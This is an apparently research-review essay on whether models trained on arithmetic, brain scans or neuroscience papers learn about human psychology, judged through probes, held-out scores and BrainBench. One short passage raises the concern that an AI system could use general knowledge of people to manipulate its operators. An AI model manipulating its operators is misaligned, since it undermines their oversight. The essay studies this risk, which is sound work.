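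The even chance of $110 gets a weight of w(0.5) = 0.42. If α is 0.8, the subjective value of $110 is 43.0 and that of $50 is 22.9. The gamble is then worth 0.42 × 43.0 = 18.1, less than the 22.9 for the certain $50, so the theory predicts the cautious choice that many people make.

For delayed payments, the corresponding theory is hyperbolic discounting, in which an amount x due after t days is worth x / (1 + kt), so the first days of waiting reduce its value more than later ones do. In Arithmetic-GPT's inputs, an amount instead shrinks by a constant proportion per day, month or year, and Zhu and colleagues chose these factors inconsistently. They treat a factor of 0.99 a day as equivalent to 0.85 a year, but 0.99 compounded over 365 days is about 0.03. The model's input for the same wait could therefore differ greatly depending on the unit, which is a reason to trust the results on gambles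 more.

### The scores on held-out problems

The paper's main results come from regressions fitted and scored on the same problems, with adjusted R² as a correction. This is risky with 960 inputs. On cpc18, a regression could fit all 270 problems exactly. The usual correction is also invalid there, because it divides by the number of problems minus the number of inputs minus one, which is negative.

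The cross-validated scores are safer to rely on than those in the main results. Zhu and colleagues scored everything by squared correlation, and for the regressions on activations they used a LASSO penalty, which discourages large weights and sets many of them to zero. Cross-validation matters most for the neural network they trained directly on the features of the choice problems, which scored 97.8% on cpc18 in the main results but only 50.3% on held-out problems.

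The held-out scores, as percentages of the variance in human choices, were:

| Predictor | choices13k | cpc18 | gershman20 | agrawal23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological | 57.7 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 83.7 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform | 56.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 | 81.5 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological, ablated | 38.5 | 33.6 | 55.3 | 68.3 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform, ablated | 38.5 | 21.9 | 51.1 | 54.0 |
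| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 33.1 | 23.5 | 15.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, problems as text | 54.0 | 35.0 | 52.7 | 89.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, problems as arithmetic | 38.6 | 20.8 | 54.9 | 87.6 |
| Neural network on problem features | 62.3 | 50.3 | 58.7 | 84.9 |

The standard errors are at most 1.5 points on choices13k but 3 to 5 points on cpc18, where small differences mean little. They reflect only variation in how the problems were split, and a second Arithmetic-GPT trained from different random weights might score differently.

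### What training contributed

Training on arithmetic made human choices much easier to predict with a linear method. The trained model beats the untrained one by 25 points on choices13k and by 28 to 42 points on the other three datasets.

Most of that gain on choices13k depends on correct answers. Training on the same kinds of numbers without correct answers raised the score from 33.1% to 38.5%, and including correct answers raised it to 57.7%. But on gershman20, the ablated ecological model scored 55.3% and the intact one 57.1%, a difference of about one standard error. Correct arithmetic therefore accounted for little of the gain on gershman20, and the rest may have come just from learning to handle numbers and exponents.

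The form of the equations suggests one reason why correct answers help with gambles. Every answer starts with a plus or minus sign. If the researchers recorded the activations at the equals sign, as their diagram suggests, the model was trained to predict that sign from the last layer's output there. When the expression subtracts gamble B from gamble A, the sign shows which gamble has the higher expected value. Training would therefore put a good predictor of human choices in the layer that the probe reads. The ablation randomizes this sign under either description.

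Arithmetic-GPT's activations evidently provide more than the difference in expected value, though, and more than prospect theory captures. Logistic regression on the difference in expected value alone explained 31.6% on choices13k, about as much as the untrained network. Prospect theory, fitted to the human choices, explained 51.5%. Both figures come from the main results, but these predictors have so few parameters that overfitting should be minor.

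Beating a classic psychological theory is weak evidence by itself. On agrawal23, hyperbolic discounting explained 36.1% of the variance and the untrained network explained 50.4%. Random weights encode nothing about patience, so the untrained network must have done better because its probe could fit a much wider range of functions to the labels.

The neural network trained on problem features was 4.6 points ahead of the ecological model on choices13k and within two points of it on the other datasets. Arithmetic-GPT's activations recover 84% of the gap between the untrained model and this network on choices13k. Zhu and colleagues did not report results for a linear probe on the problem features, so the table doesn't show how much easier the activations are to use than the raw numbers.

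The amount of training data hardly affected the score on choices13k. A model trained on only 10,000 equations also scored 57.7%. Model size had a larger effect. A model with a million weights scored 54.7%, and one with 30,000 scored 30.6%. But the smallest model has 16 activations per expression, so its probe had 48 inputs instead of 960. The drop could come from a weaker model, a weaker probe or both. Testing an untrained model of the same size would have helped to separate these explanations.

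The experiment appears to have no published replication or critique. Its closest successor, *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), trains text models to explain people's risky choices in writing. It addresses a different question, and its models had already been trained on a great deal of text about people.

### Preferences learned from the labels

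The least interesting explanation is that training gave Arithmetic-GPT's last layer many useful quantities, and a logistic regression fitted to about 11,700 human answers captured how people weigh them. These quantities would include which gamble is better on average and perhaps how large each product is.

All the scores above are compatible with this explanation. Zhu and colleagues could have tested it directly by training the same regression on the choices of invented agents, but they report no control task.

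A comparison with Llama 3 also supports this explanation. Llama 3 was trained on a vast amount of human writing, which must include descriptions of risk aversion and accounts of people taking or refusing risks, while Arithmetic-GPT has never processed a sentence. Yet on choices13k the probe does better on Arithmetic-GPT, by 3.7 points when Llama receives the problems as text and by 19.1 when it receives them as arithmetic. This ranking suggests that probe scores mostly measure how conveniently a model represents the numbers in a gamble, rather than how much it knows about human psychology. Llama was poor at arithmetic, giving the right whole-number part of an expected value in only 21% to 39% of test equations.

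Researchers could also run a simple test that needs no human labels for training. Across problems, they could correlate the probability that Arithmetic-GPT gives to a minus sign with the share of people who chose B. The test uses no probe, so any match would have to come from the model. Zhu and colleagues did something similar with Llama 3, whose probabilities for each option explained only 14.2% of the variance on choices13k. They don't report the equivalent for Arithmetic-GPT.

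### A calculation that people and the model share

Zhu and colleagues prefer the explanation that choosing well between gambles requires something like the calculation the model learned. They suggest that people depart from expected value mainly because they make errors in that calculation. The cases that are hard for people might also be hard for a network trained on the same calculation, and its activations would then resemble human judgment even though it had no information from people.

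*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) provides some support. It tested whether the patterns that prospect theory describes require risk. Participants imagined 100 boxes, for example 10 containing $25 each and 90 empty. In the gamble, they would receive the contents of one random box. In a "mirror" of the gamble, they would receive the average over all the boxes, in this case $2.50 for certain. People valued the two almost identically, and overvalued both. Oprea also found apparent loss aversion where nobody could lose anything. If these findings are right, much of what looks like an attitude to risk is difficulty adding up a payoff that comes in pieces, and an arithmetic model could plausibly share that difficulty.

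The finding is in serious doubt. A reanalysis on the blog Data Colada found that 75% of participants made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of a mirror was its expected value, while the median valuation of a gamble followed prospect theory. According to the blog, confused people would seem to follow prospect theory because someone who answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will, on average, overvalue a 10% chance of $25 and undervalue a 90% chance. About 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing the 10% chance above the 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Oprea replied that average valuations of mirrors still depart from expected value in the predicted direction when the confused participants are excluded.

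If the critics are right, people who understand a gamble turn it down because they dislike the risk, and we have no reason to expect a model trained only on arithmetic to reproduce that dislike.

Arithmetic-GPT's performance doesn't fit the idea of shared errors very well either. On equations with realistic numbers, the ecological model gave the correct answer an average probability of 98%, and the uniform model gave it 93%. The ecological model also predicted human choices better, but if shared errors were the explanation, we would expect a somewhat less accurate model to resemble people more. The model might still be less certain on problems that people find difficult, even when its answer is right. Checking that would require comparing its uncertainty with human choices problem by problem.

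People and the model could also share nothing more than a response to expected value, which says little about human psychology in particular.

### Human traces in the number frequencies

Information about people might also have entered through the ecological training data. The frequencies of the amounts go back to *Decision by sampling*, in which Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006) analyzed a year of payments into and out of accounts at a large British bank. In both directions, a payment twice as large was roughly half as common. For probabilities, they took 71 English phrases, such as "highly unlikely", asked 40 people what number each one suggested, and counted how often the phrases occur in a 100-million-word corpus. Phrases for very low and very high probabilities were the most common.

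Stewart and colleagues used these frequencies to explain prospect theory, proposing that people judge an amount or a probability by its rank among those they remember. Small payments are common, so moving from £10 to £60 passes many remembered payments, while moving from £1,010 to £1,060 passes very few. An extra £50 therefore seems to matter less as the amount grows. Ranking the probability phrases this way gives a curve with γ at 0.59, close to the values estimated from people's choices between gambles. If this theory is correct, the frequencies account for a large part of human risk attitudes, and a model could absorb that part from numbers alone.

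Such a leak, however, accounts for very little of the probe's success in this experiment. The uniform model, whose data contain none of these frequencies, scored 56.4% on choices13k, only 1.3 points below the ecological model. Zhu and colleagues also tried nine combinations of distributions, including one in which middling probabilities were the most common, the reverse of the human pattern, and all nine scored between 55.5% and 57.7%. The differences were larger on agrawal23, but the best score (85.9%) came from a set in which large amounts were much rarer than in the bank data, so realism does not explain the improvement.

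Even the 1.3-point difference may have nothing to do with people. The ecological model was better at arithmetic than the uniform one, which would give the probe more accurate quantities to work with. On equations with uniform numbers, it still gave the correct answer an average probability of 94%, compared with 83% for the uniform model. The researchers suggest that frequent repetition of similar numbers makes learning easier.

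A weaker kind of human influence affects all the training sets. The researchers chose the task because a rational person would need it to make these choices, and they kept amounts between 0 and 300 to match the experiments. These decisions probably made the activations more useful for the probe, although they gave the model no information about whether people like risk.

### Prospect-theory curves without labels

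One of the paper's results avoids the learned-mapping concern, because Zhu and colleagues obtained it without training anything on human choices. They gave the ecological model single numbers, such as probabilities from 0 to 1, and recorded its activations. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the numbers on a line so that the distances between them match the distances between their activations as closely as possible. Plotting each number's position on the line against its true value gives a curve that shows how the model spaces the numbers.

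The curves resemble those of prospect theory. Probabilities near 0.5 lie close together, while those near 0 and 1 are spread out. Amounts flatten out as they grow, and the curve is steeper for losses than for gains. Delays also follow a roughly hyperbolic curve. The researchers fitted the standard formulas to these curves and compared the results with typical human values:

| Quantity | Model's activations | People |
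|---|---|---|
| Probability weighting (γ) | 0.58 | 0.61 to about 0.7 |
| Curvature for gains (α) | 0.42 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Curvature for losses (β) | 0.45 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Loss aversion (λ) | 1.4 | about 2.25 |
| Discounting (k) | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The paper describes this as a quantitative match, which overstates the fit. The discounting figure is within the human range and the probability figure is close to it, but both curvature figures fall outside, and loss aversion is much weaker than in people. The curves also have jumps that the smooth formulas lack. Reducing 320 activations to a single line discards most of the information they contain, so the model may not use the spacing that the curve shows.

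The models trained on the other three datasets produced less human-like curves, so the shape seems to come largely from the frequencies. A network trained on many probabilities near 0 and 1 benefits from distinguishing them precisely. The figure of 0.58 is almost the same as the 0.59 that Stewart and colleagues got by ranking English phrases, without a neural network. The agreement is worse for amounts. Their formula gives a curvature of about 0.06 when applied to the bank frequencies, far more extreme than the model's 0.42, so the model isn't simply ranking numbers.

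People's curves may have a similar origin. Stewart, Reimers and Harris found that how people convert amounts, probabilities and delays into subjective values varies with the distribution of the numbers around them. If the origins are similar, the model's curves are the paper's best evidence that a model trained on human number frequencies can acquire a human-like sense of quantity.

But it doesn't explain the probe's success, because the uniform model predicts choices almost as well without the human-like curves. The probe seems to rely mainly on quantities that both models compute, and it can use its labels to learn any remaining distortion.

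### The same method on a model trained on human text

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, had earlier used almost the same method on a model that learned from human writing. They gave descriptions of choice problems to Llama 65B, a large language model from Meta, recorded its last-layer activations, and fitted a regularized logistic regression to predict people's choices from those activations. They call this finetuning, but they trained only a linear layer and left Llama's weights unchanged. The resulting model, CENTaUR, is a linear probe in the terms used here, and is a different system from the later Centaur.

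On held-out problems from choices13k, the probe had a total loss of about 48,000, where lower is better. BEAST, a psychological model designed for such gambles, had a loss of 49,400, and Llama's own answers had a loss of 96,200, close to that of guessing. The probe also had a lower loss than the best psychological model, about 26,000 compared with 29,000, on a task in which people repeatedly choose between two slot machines and learn the payoffs as they go.

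The gap between the probe and Llama's own answers has two possible explanations. The probe may have added human preferences that Llama lacked, or Llama may have represented how people choose without using this in its answers, since the prompts told it to maximize the money it received and did not ask what a person would do. Binz and Schulz did not compare the probe with one trained on an untrained Llama, or with a flexible predictor trained on the raw numbers, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

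The researchers also tested their Llama probe on a new task, which was not done with Arithmetic-GPT's probe. They trained the probe on both the gambles and the slot machines, then applied it to a third experiment, in which people chose between an option with stated odds and one they knew only from experience. People in that experiment relied too heavily on the stated odds. The probe reproduced this pattern without training on any of those choices, though the researchers used a few of them to tune two settings. Its loss was 4,521, compared with 5,978 for guessing. This result makes it less likely that the probe had merely fitted the details of one dataset, but it doesn't show whether the human tendency came from Llama or from the labels.

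There is independent reason to think that some of the psychology is in a model like Llama, because text models readily pick up biases from descriptions of them. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B the abstracts of three scientific reviews of loss aversion. The reviews' estimates of λ were 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The models' own choices were more loss-averse after reviews that reported stronger loss aversion, even though the texts presented it as a bias. In another experiment, the models were told that people prefer 12 units of one invented currency to 11 units of another of equal value. That preference only shows that people like having more money, but the models began to favor the first currency.

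Arithmetic-GPT could not have learned about people in this way, since it was trained only on arithmetic, but a science-only model trained on papers could. Yechiam and Tarabeih placed the reviews in the prompt, and training on them might have a weaker effect. But a research paper on loss aversion is scientific data by any ordinary definition, and it describes human choices more precisely than most other text. Developers who want a model to learn little about people would have to leave psychology and behavioral economics out of its training data, along with novels and chat logs.

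## Models trained on brain scans

Scientific data can include direct measurements of people, such as brain scans, as well as written descriptions of them. Brain scans are a useful test case because they predict people's scores on cognitive tests moderately well. Yet the activations of several models trained on brain scans hardly predict those scores at all. By contrast, a probe on Arithmetic-GPT's activations predicted human choices well, even though the model's training data held little or no information about people.

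### From scans to correlations

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which roughly follow the activity of nearby neurons. A scanner records these changes at many thousands of points in the brain, typically every one to three seconds. Researchers usually average the measurements within each of a few hundred regions, giving one series of numbers per region.

Functional connectivity is the correlation between the activity of two regions over the course of a scan. Let zᵢ(t) be the activity of region i at time t, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Over T measurements, the connectivity between regions i and j is

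Cᵢⱼ = (1/T) Σ zᵢ(t) × zⱼ(t)

where the sum runs over all the measurements. With 424 regions there are 89,676 pairs, so a scan becomes a list of 89,676 correlations.

These correlations are averages of products, so they can differ between people whose average activity is the same:

| | Region 1, four measurements | Region 2, four measurements | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 |
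| Second person | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | −1 |

Each region's activity averages 0 in both people, so a linear probe on the averages can't distinguish the two people. If people are resting, the separate measurements are not much more useful to a linear probe, because different people's brain activity doesn't rise and fall at the same moments.

### Filling in hidden signal

A foundation model is a large model that researchers train once on broad data and then reuse for many tasks. Brain foundation models mostly train without labels, by filling in hidden parts of a scan. BrainLM, for example, receives each brain region's activity in short stretches called patches. An encoder computes activations for the visible patches, and a decoder uses them to estimate the hidden ones. Training reduces the average squared difference between the estimated and the true signal. *Scaling Vision Transformers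 for Functional MRI with Flat Maps* (Lane, Tripathy and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to train a family of models called CortexMAE, with 90% of each 16-second clip hidden.

To fill in so much missing signal, a model has to learn which brain regions tend to be active together, so its activations might summarize a person's connectivity.

Other models vary the task. Brain-JEPA predicts a network's activations for the hidden parts instead of the signal itself. BrainMass takes the connectivity matrix as input, so the correlations are computed before training starts.

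### Cognitive scores from frozen models

*The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (Marraffini, Mahuas et al., 2026) tested whether these three models capture differences in cognition. The scans came from 955 people at rest in the Human Connectome Project (HCP) and 876 people watching a movie in AOMIC, an Amsterdam collection. The cognition score was the main factor behind 58 behavioral measures for HCP and a composite from an intelligence test for AOMIC.

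As their probe, they used kernel ridge regression, which here predicts a person's score from the scores of people with similar features. They ran ten-fold cross-validation 20 times, for 200 held-out results per method, and kept HCP participants from the same family together when they split the data. They also ran the same regression on connectivity computed from each model's own input, which serves as the raw-input baseline. The average correlations between predicted and true scores were:

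| Model | HCP, embedding | HCP, input connectivity | AOMIC, embedding | AOMIC, input connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, 111 million weights | 0.050 | 0.393 | 0.126 | 0.306 |
| BrainLM, 650 million weights | 0.003 | 0.393 | 0.065 | 0.306 |
| Brain-JEPA | 0.004 | 0.352 | 0.069 | 0.313 |
| BrainMass | 0.452 | 0.504 | 0.275 | 0.311 |

The larger BrainLM's embedding was useless for predicting the HCP score. Connectivity predicted it much better, but accounted for only about an eighth of the variation between people (R² = 0.127).

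The choice of embedding doesn't explain the failure. Marraffini and colleagues also tried the average over all patches, the full set of patches compressed to 500 numbers, correlations computed from the activations, and the connectivity of the reconstructed scan. No readout of BrainLM or Brain-JEPA exceeded 0.08 on HCP or 0.18 on AOMIC.

Besides information about cognition, the embeddings had lost most of what distinguishes one person from another. In another test, the researchers cut each HCP scan into segments and checked whether the most similar segment in the collection came from the same person. With connectivity, it did 87% of the time, and 84% after they compressed the correlations to 768 numbers, the size of the smaller BrainLM's embedding. With BrainLM and Brain-JEPA embeddings, it did 0.2% to 0.4% of the time, which is close to chance. BrainLM's embedding was nearly identical for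 everyone. The connectivity segments were longer, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

BrainMass is a partial exception. Its embedding predicted cognition well, scoring 0.452 on HCP, but not as well as the connectivity matrix it received as input, which scored 0.504. That matrix is the right baseline for BrainMass. BrainLM's baseline of 0.393 isn't comparable because it uses a different division of the brain into regions.

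The larger BrainLM did worse than the smaller one on both datasets, which Marraffini and colleagues take as a sign that extra capacity goes into fitting irrelevant signal. The evidence for this is thin because they compared only two sizes, both models scored close to zero on HCP, and results varied by about 0.1 from fold to fold. Lane and colleagues found that their own models improved with size up to about 37 million weights and then leveled off.

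### Why the models lost the information

Marraffini and colleagues blame the training objective. Heartbeat, breathing, head movement and scanner drift cause much of the variation in an fMRI signal, and a model trained to minimize squared error reduces it most by reproducing the largest sources of variation. If, to use made-up numbers, these sources account for 99% of the variation and activity related to cognition accounts for 1%, a model that reproduces only the first part is already 99% of the way to a perfect reconstruction, and learning the rest would reduce its error very little. Brain-JEPA doesn't reconstruct the signal, but its targets come from the same data, so the researchers expect it to have the same problem.

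They also claim, more specifically, that the models fail because they lose three-way patterns, measured by the average of zᵢ × zⱼ × zₖ over time for every set of three regions. In BrainLM's reconstructions, the squared error in these averages was 2.6 to 6.2 times as large as the averages' total size, so a reconstruction with no three-way patterns would have been more accurate.

This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary connectivity contains only pairwise correlations and still predicts cognition. BrainLM must have lost some of those correlations too. The paper describes them as partially preserved, and on one measure the error was 29% to 47%. But on HCP the squared error was 2.7 to 2.9 times the size of the correlations, so guessing zero for every pair would have been more accurate. The three-way averages, used directly, also predicted cognition less well than connectivity did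 (0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 on AOMIC).

The researchers attribute that result to noise, since short scans give poor estimates of millions of three-way averages. They got better predictions by using the three-way patterns to choose combinations of regions and then computing ordinary connectivity between those combinations. This raised the correlation on HCP from 0.393 to 0.431, but the gain was not statistically significant after they corrected for overlapping folds.

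The broader argument about large and small sources of variation doesn't depend on three-way patterns. Lane and colleagues tested a related idea by removing the strongest components from the signal their model had to reconstruct. Removing two components raised a probe's accuracy at recognizing what a person was looking at from 29.5% to 32.1%, which was within the noise, and removing eight lowered it to 24.6%. Removing the strongest components is evidently not enough to improve accuracy, at least for that reconstruction target.

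Marraffini and colleagues' best evidence that the objective matters comes from finetuning. They trained BrainLM further, without cognitive scores, using a new objective that rewarded reconstructions for matching the input's connectivity within 80 combinations of regions. After finetuning on HCP scans, connectivity computed from the reconstructed signal predicted the HCP score at 0.392 for both model sizes, against 0.393 for the original scans. Evidently, neither the architecture nor the size prevented this. But a model that has learned to copy its input's connectivity should predict the score about as well as the input does, so the result doesn't show that BrainLM had learned anything about cognition.

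The embedding's predictions did not recover after the same finetuning. The smaller model's embedding predicted the HCP score at 0.015. In versions finetuned on AOMIC, connectivity from the reconstructed HCP scans reached about 0.38, while every readout of the encoder's activations stayed between −0.07 and 0.06. The encoder is the decoder's only source of information about a particular scan, so the activations must have contained the information the decoder used, but in a form the regressions could not pick up.

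Finetuning on cognitive scores improved some embeddings. Brain-JEPA's result on AOMIC rose from 0.069 to 0.301. Marraffini and colleagues discount this because the finetuning directly optimized the evaluation measure on the same people. Learned mappings raise the same concern, but here the labels changed the model as well as the probe.

### Models that do better

Whether other models beat connectivity depends on what the probe has to predict. Lane and colleagues compared three ways of presenting a scan to a model. One averages activity within 400 regions, another keeps the three-dimensional volume, and the third unfolds the brain's surface into a flat map, so that a scan becomes a video. They also built Brainmarks, a public benchmark that runs the same tests on their models, earlier ones and a connectivity baseline. For personal traits, the probe was logistic regression on each model's average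 activations. The results, in percent, included:

| Trait | Connectivity | Flat maps | Volumes | BrainLM | Brain-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 59.8 | 61.4 | 60.4 | 48.5 | 52.6 |
| ADHD | 57.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 58.6 | 62.4 | 64.3 | 55.5 | 62.1 |
| Parkinson's disease | 58.0 | 58.8 | 59.1 | 52.7 | 56.8 |
| Age, four groups | 45.6 | 47.5 | 53.4 | 43.8 | 28.0 |
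| Sex | 81.9 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 64.9 | 49.3 |

The scores are balanced accuracies, which count each category equally, so guessing gives 25% for age and 50% for the rest. The flat-map and volume models beat connectivity on sex, and the volume model also beat it on age. The two models were ahead by up to six points on the diagnoses, but the test sets had only 41 to 124 people, and Lane and colleagues conclude that no model reliably beats the baseline there. They did not test prediction of a cognitive score. BrainLM and Brain-JEPA did clearly worse than connectivity on sex, which is consistent with their poor results on cognition.

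Accurate predictions of age and sex may depend more on anatomy than on brain activity. The cortex thins with age, and a model given the full volume may detect this. Lane and colleagues also trained a flat-map model without first rescaling each point's activity over time, which would have removed fixed differences in tissue. A probe on this model identified which of 21 tasks a person was doing only 16.1% of the time, no better than always naming the most common task. It still identified sex with 79.1% accuracy.

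The models beat connectivity by far more when the target was what a person was doing or seeing at the time. For these tests, Lane and colleagues used a nonlinear probe that learns which patches to attend to. On the 21 tasks, the flat-map model scored 98.9% and connectivity scored 82.4%. On 24 categories of pictures, such as zebras and pizzas, the flat-map model scored 31.0% and connectivity scored 7.4%. Connectivity is a weak baseline here, because 16 measurements are far too few to estimate correlations well.

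A stronger baseline was a model trained only on ordinary videos. Given the flat maps as video, it reached 95.8% on tasks and 24.3% on pictures. Training on brain scans instead of ordinary video added only about 3 points on tasks and 7 on pictures, although the video model was also larger. Much of the probe's success must come from general features of moving images and from the labels it was trained on.

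CoFlu-Brain (Sui, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) takes connectivity matrices as input, as BrainMass does. Sui and colleagues repeatedly split the measurements in each scan into two random sets, computed connectivity from each, and trained the model to predict its representation of one set from the other. This trains the model to capture what stays the same across a person's scan, which should help preserve differences between people. With linear probes, CoFlu-Brain outperformed four earlier models on eight of nine tests covering sex, age and diagnoses. For age in one group of adults, its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.64, compared with 0.32 for BrainLM. Sui and colleagues compared it only with other models, so their results don't show whether it outperforms plain connectivity. They also didn't test cognition.

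One positive result concerns cognition. In *Towards a general-purpose foundation model for fMRI analysis*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) finetuned NeuroSTORM on labels and predicted an HCP cognitive score at 0.328, compared with 0.317 for an earlier model, SwiFT. Their listed comparison methods include neural networks on connectivity but no plain regression. They also used a different cognitive score from Marraffini and colleagues, so 0.328 can't be compared directly with 0.393.

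The two papers share one HCP measure, a short screening test for dementia. NeuroSTORM scored 0.372 at predicting it, while Marraffini and colleagues got 0.03 or less from ordinary connectivity in a preliminary analysis. NeuroSTORM may have scored higher because it receives the full volume or because it learned from labels, but the papers also split and prepared their data differently. Finding the reason would require testing both methods on the same people and the same splits.

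### What the data carry and what a model exposes

Resting brain scans contain information about cognition that a fairly simple regression can extract, but someone who probed only the larger BrainLM's embedding would conclude that they contain none. A probe's score therefore applies to a particular model and readout, and can be a very poor measure of what the dataset contains.

This matters for a developer who audits one science-only model and then trains another on the same data. The second model might have a different objective, as the finetuned BrainLM did, or receive the data in a different form, as BrainMass did. Either change could expose information that probes of the first model missed. To find out what information the data contain, the developer also has to train predictors directly on the data, prepared in more than one way. On HCP, the connectivity baseline ranged from 0.352 to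 0.542, depending on how Marraffini and colleagues prepared the scans and divided up the brain.

The worry about learned mappings also applies to predictors trained on the raw data. The scans show that people's connectivity differs, but the regression learned from its labels which patterns go with high scores.

The same distinction between data and model applies to models trained on human DNA, but results from brain scans can't show how much those models would expose.

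### Predicting a test score and knowing how people think

A cognitive score ranks people by how well they do on tests, so to predict it, a probe only needs features that differ between high and low scorers. It doesn't need any information about how those people reason, what they want or which mistakes they make. Even a perfect prediction of the score wouldn't reveal whether a person would take a guaranteed $50 over a 50% chance of $110.

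Such a probe could also miss general knowledge about people. If everyone overweighted small chances to the same degree, a model might represent that tendency accurately, but this wouldn't help distinguish one person's score from another's. Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about manipulation is mostly about this kind of knowledge, because a system can use it on operators it has never measured.

Recognizing what someone is doing or seeing comes closer to the content of thought, but the probe needs a scan of that person's brain. A system that deals with its operators through text or code wouldn't have one. To test whether a model trained on scans had learned something more general, researchers would need something to predict, such as how people's choices change when the same gamble is described differently, and a way to pose the question in a form the model can process.

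## Tests on scientific text that need no trained probe

Researchers can test a model trained on scientific papers without training a probe, because the model can process descriptions of experiments on people. For example, they can give it a description of people choosing between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $110, then compare the probabilities it assigns to two endings, "most participants chose the certain $50" and "most participants chose the gamble".

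Researchers still need to know what people chose to score the test, but scoring doesn't adjust any weights, so the learned-mapping worry arises only in a very weak form. If researchers try two versions of a test and report the one that scores better, the correct answers have influenced the result. But a choice between two versions can convey at most one bit of information about those answers, whereas a probe may have hundreds of weights to fit.

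One ending may also be more probable for reasons unrelated to people, such as containing more common words. Changing the gamble can help check for this. If the prize rises from $110 to $500, a model that has learned how people choose should raise the probability of the second ending relative to the first.

Another kind of label-free test compares distances between the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a model uses to represent words. The human-like curves from Arithmetic-GPT's activations were also based on distances.

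### Telling real results from altered ones

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. For each abstract, neuroscientists wrote a second version with the same background and methods but different results, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The task is to pick the original, and 171 neuroscience experts got it right 63.4% of the time.

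For a language model, the researchers compute the perplexity of each version and count the lower one as the model's choice. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to the model:

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ log pᵢ)

Here t is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives token i, given the tokens before it. If a text has four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, its perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 2 × 4 × 2, or about 2.38. If changing the third token lowers the probability at that position to 1/8 and leaves the others unchanged, the perplexity rises to about 2.83, and the rule picks the original. In a real abstract, changing a word also affects the probabilities of the words after it.

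Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, applied this rule to a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They trained it from random weights on only neuroscience text, 1.3 billion tokens from about 333,000 abstracts and 123,000 full articles. These were published between 2002 and 2022, so the model could not have memorized the test abstracts.

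The model picked the real results 63% of the time. With 200 abstracts, the margin of error is about 7 points. The model therefore did clearly better than guessing, but its close match with the experts is partly luck. A larger version with 774 million weights, trained on the same papers, scored 72%. General-purpose language models averaged 81.4%.

The 63% result depended on a custom tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Training from scratch with GPT-2's standard tokenizer worked less well. The standard tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging character sequences that often occur together in web pages, so it tends to split technical terms into fragments. Luo, Sun and Love built a new vocabulary of the same size from the neuroscience papers, and only 47.9% of its tokens were also in the standard one. GPT-4 classified 25.4% of the new tokens as associated with neuroscience,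 compared with 12.0% of the standard ones. The researchers think keeping terms whole helps the model use its limited data and fit more context into its input.

A custom tokenizer also removes a small source of information about people. The standard vocabulary reflects which words people often use online, so a science-only model trained with it gets some information about that usage.

Some of the accuracy could come from traces of editing. An altered result may fit badly with the rest of the abstract, and a model could detect the mismatch without knowing which result is true. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues had people and GPT-4 check the test cases for quality. When they used GPT-4 to write a second set of cases, they warned it that most of its earlier edits had contradicted the abstract's conclusion, so such mismatches did occur.

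When Luo, Sun and Love gave their models only the sentences that contained altered results, accuracy fell, so the models must use more than awkward wording in those sentences. But we can't tell from this test whether the rest of the abstract helps because the models have learned how methods relate to results or because it exposes an inconsistency.

### Human behavior or brain biology

BrainBench has five categories. The supplement to *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* gives the number of abstracts in each:

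| Category | Abstracts |
|---|---|
| Behavioral/Cognitive | 75 |
| Systems/Circuits | 51 |
| Neurobiology of Disease | 25 |
| Cellular/Molecular | 25 |
| Development/Plasticity/Repair | 24 |

All 15 general and scientific models in the main comparison beat the experts in every category, including Behavioral/Cognitive. The models include three sizes of Galactica, which was trained on a scientific corpus. Luo, Sun and Love did not report results by category for their neuroscience-only GPT-2. If it also scored 63% on the 75 behavioral abstracts, the margin of error would be about 11 points.

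A high score in this category would be only weak evidence of knowledge about human behavior. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues describe the category's purpose as understanding how the brain influences behavior, cognition and emotion. An abstract may report both what participants did and which brain regions were active, and the altered result could concern either. Some behavioral research in neuroscience also uses rats or monkeys. To measure knowledge about people, researchers would have to score only the cases where the altered result is something human participants did.

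Another comparison suggests that BrainBench mainly measures knowledge of neuroscience. TinyLlama, a general model with 1.1 billion weights, scored 70.5%, slightly below a 774-million-weight GPT-2 trained only on neuroscience papers. General text contains far more about people's everyday behavior, but it gave TinyLlama no advantage. The models also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence.

The neuroscience-only GPT-2 is also not strictly a science-only model, because its developers didn't try to exclude text about people. Its training data included papers from *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* and *Current Opinion in Behavioral Sciences*. If it does predict human behavior, that is most likely because it trained on papers about the subject.

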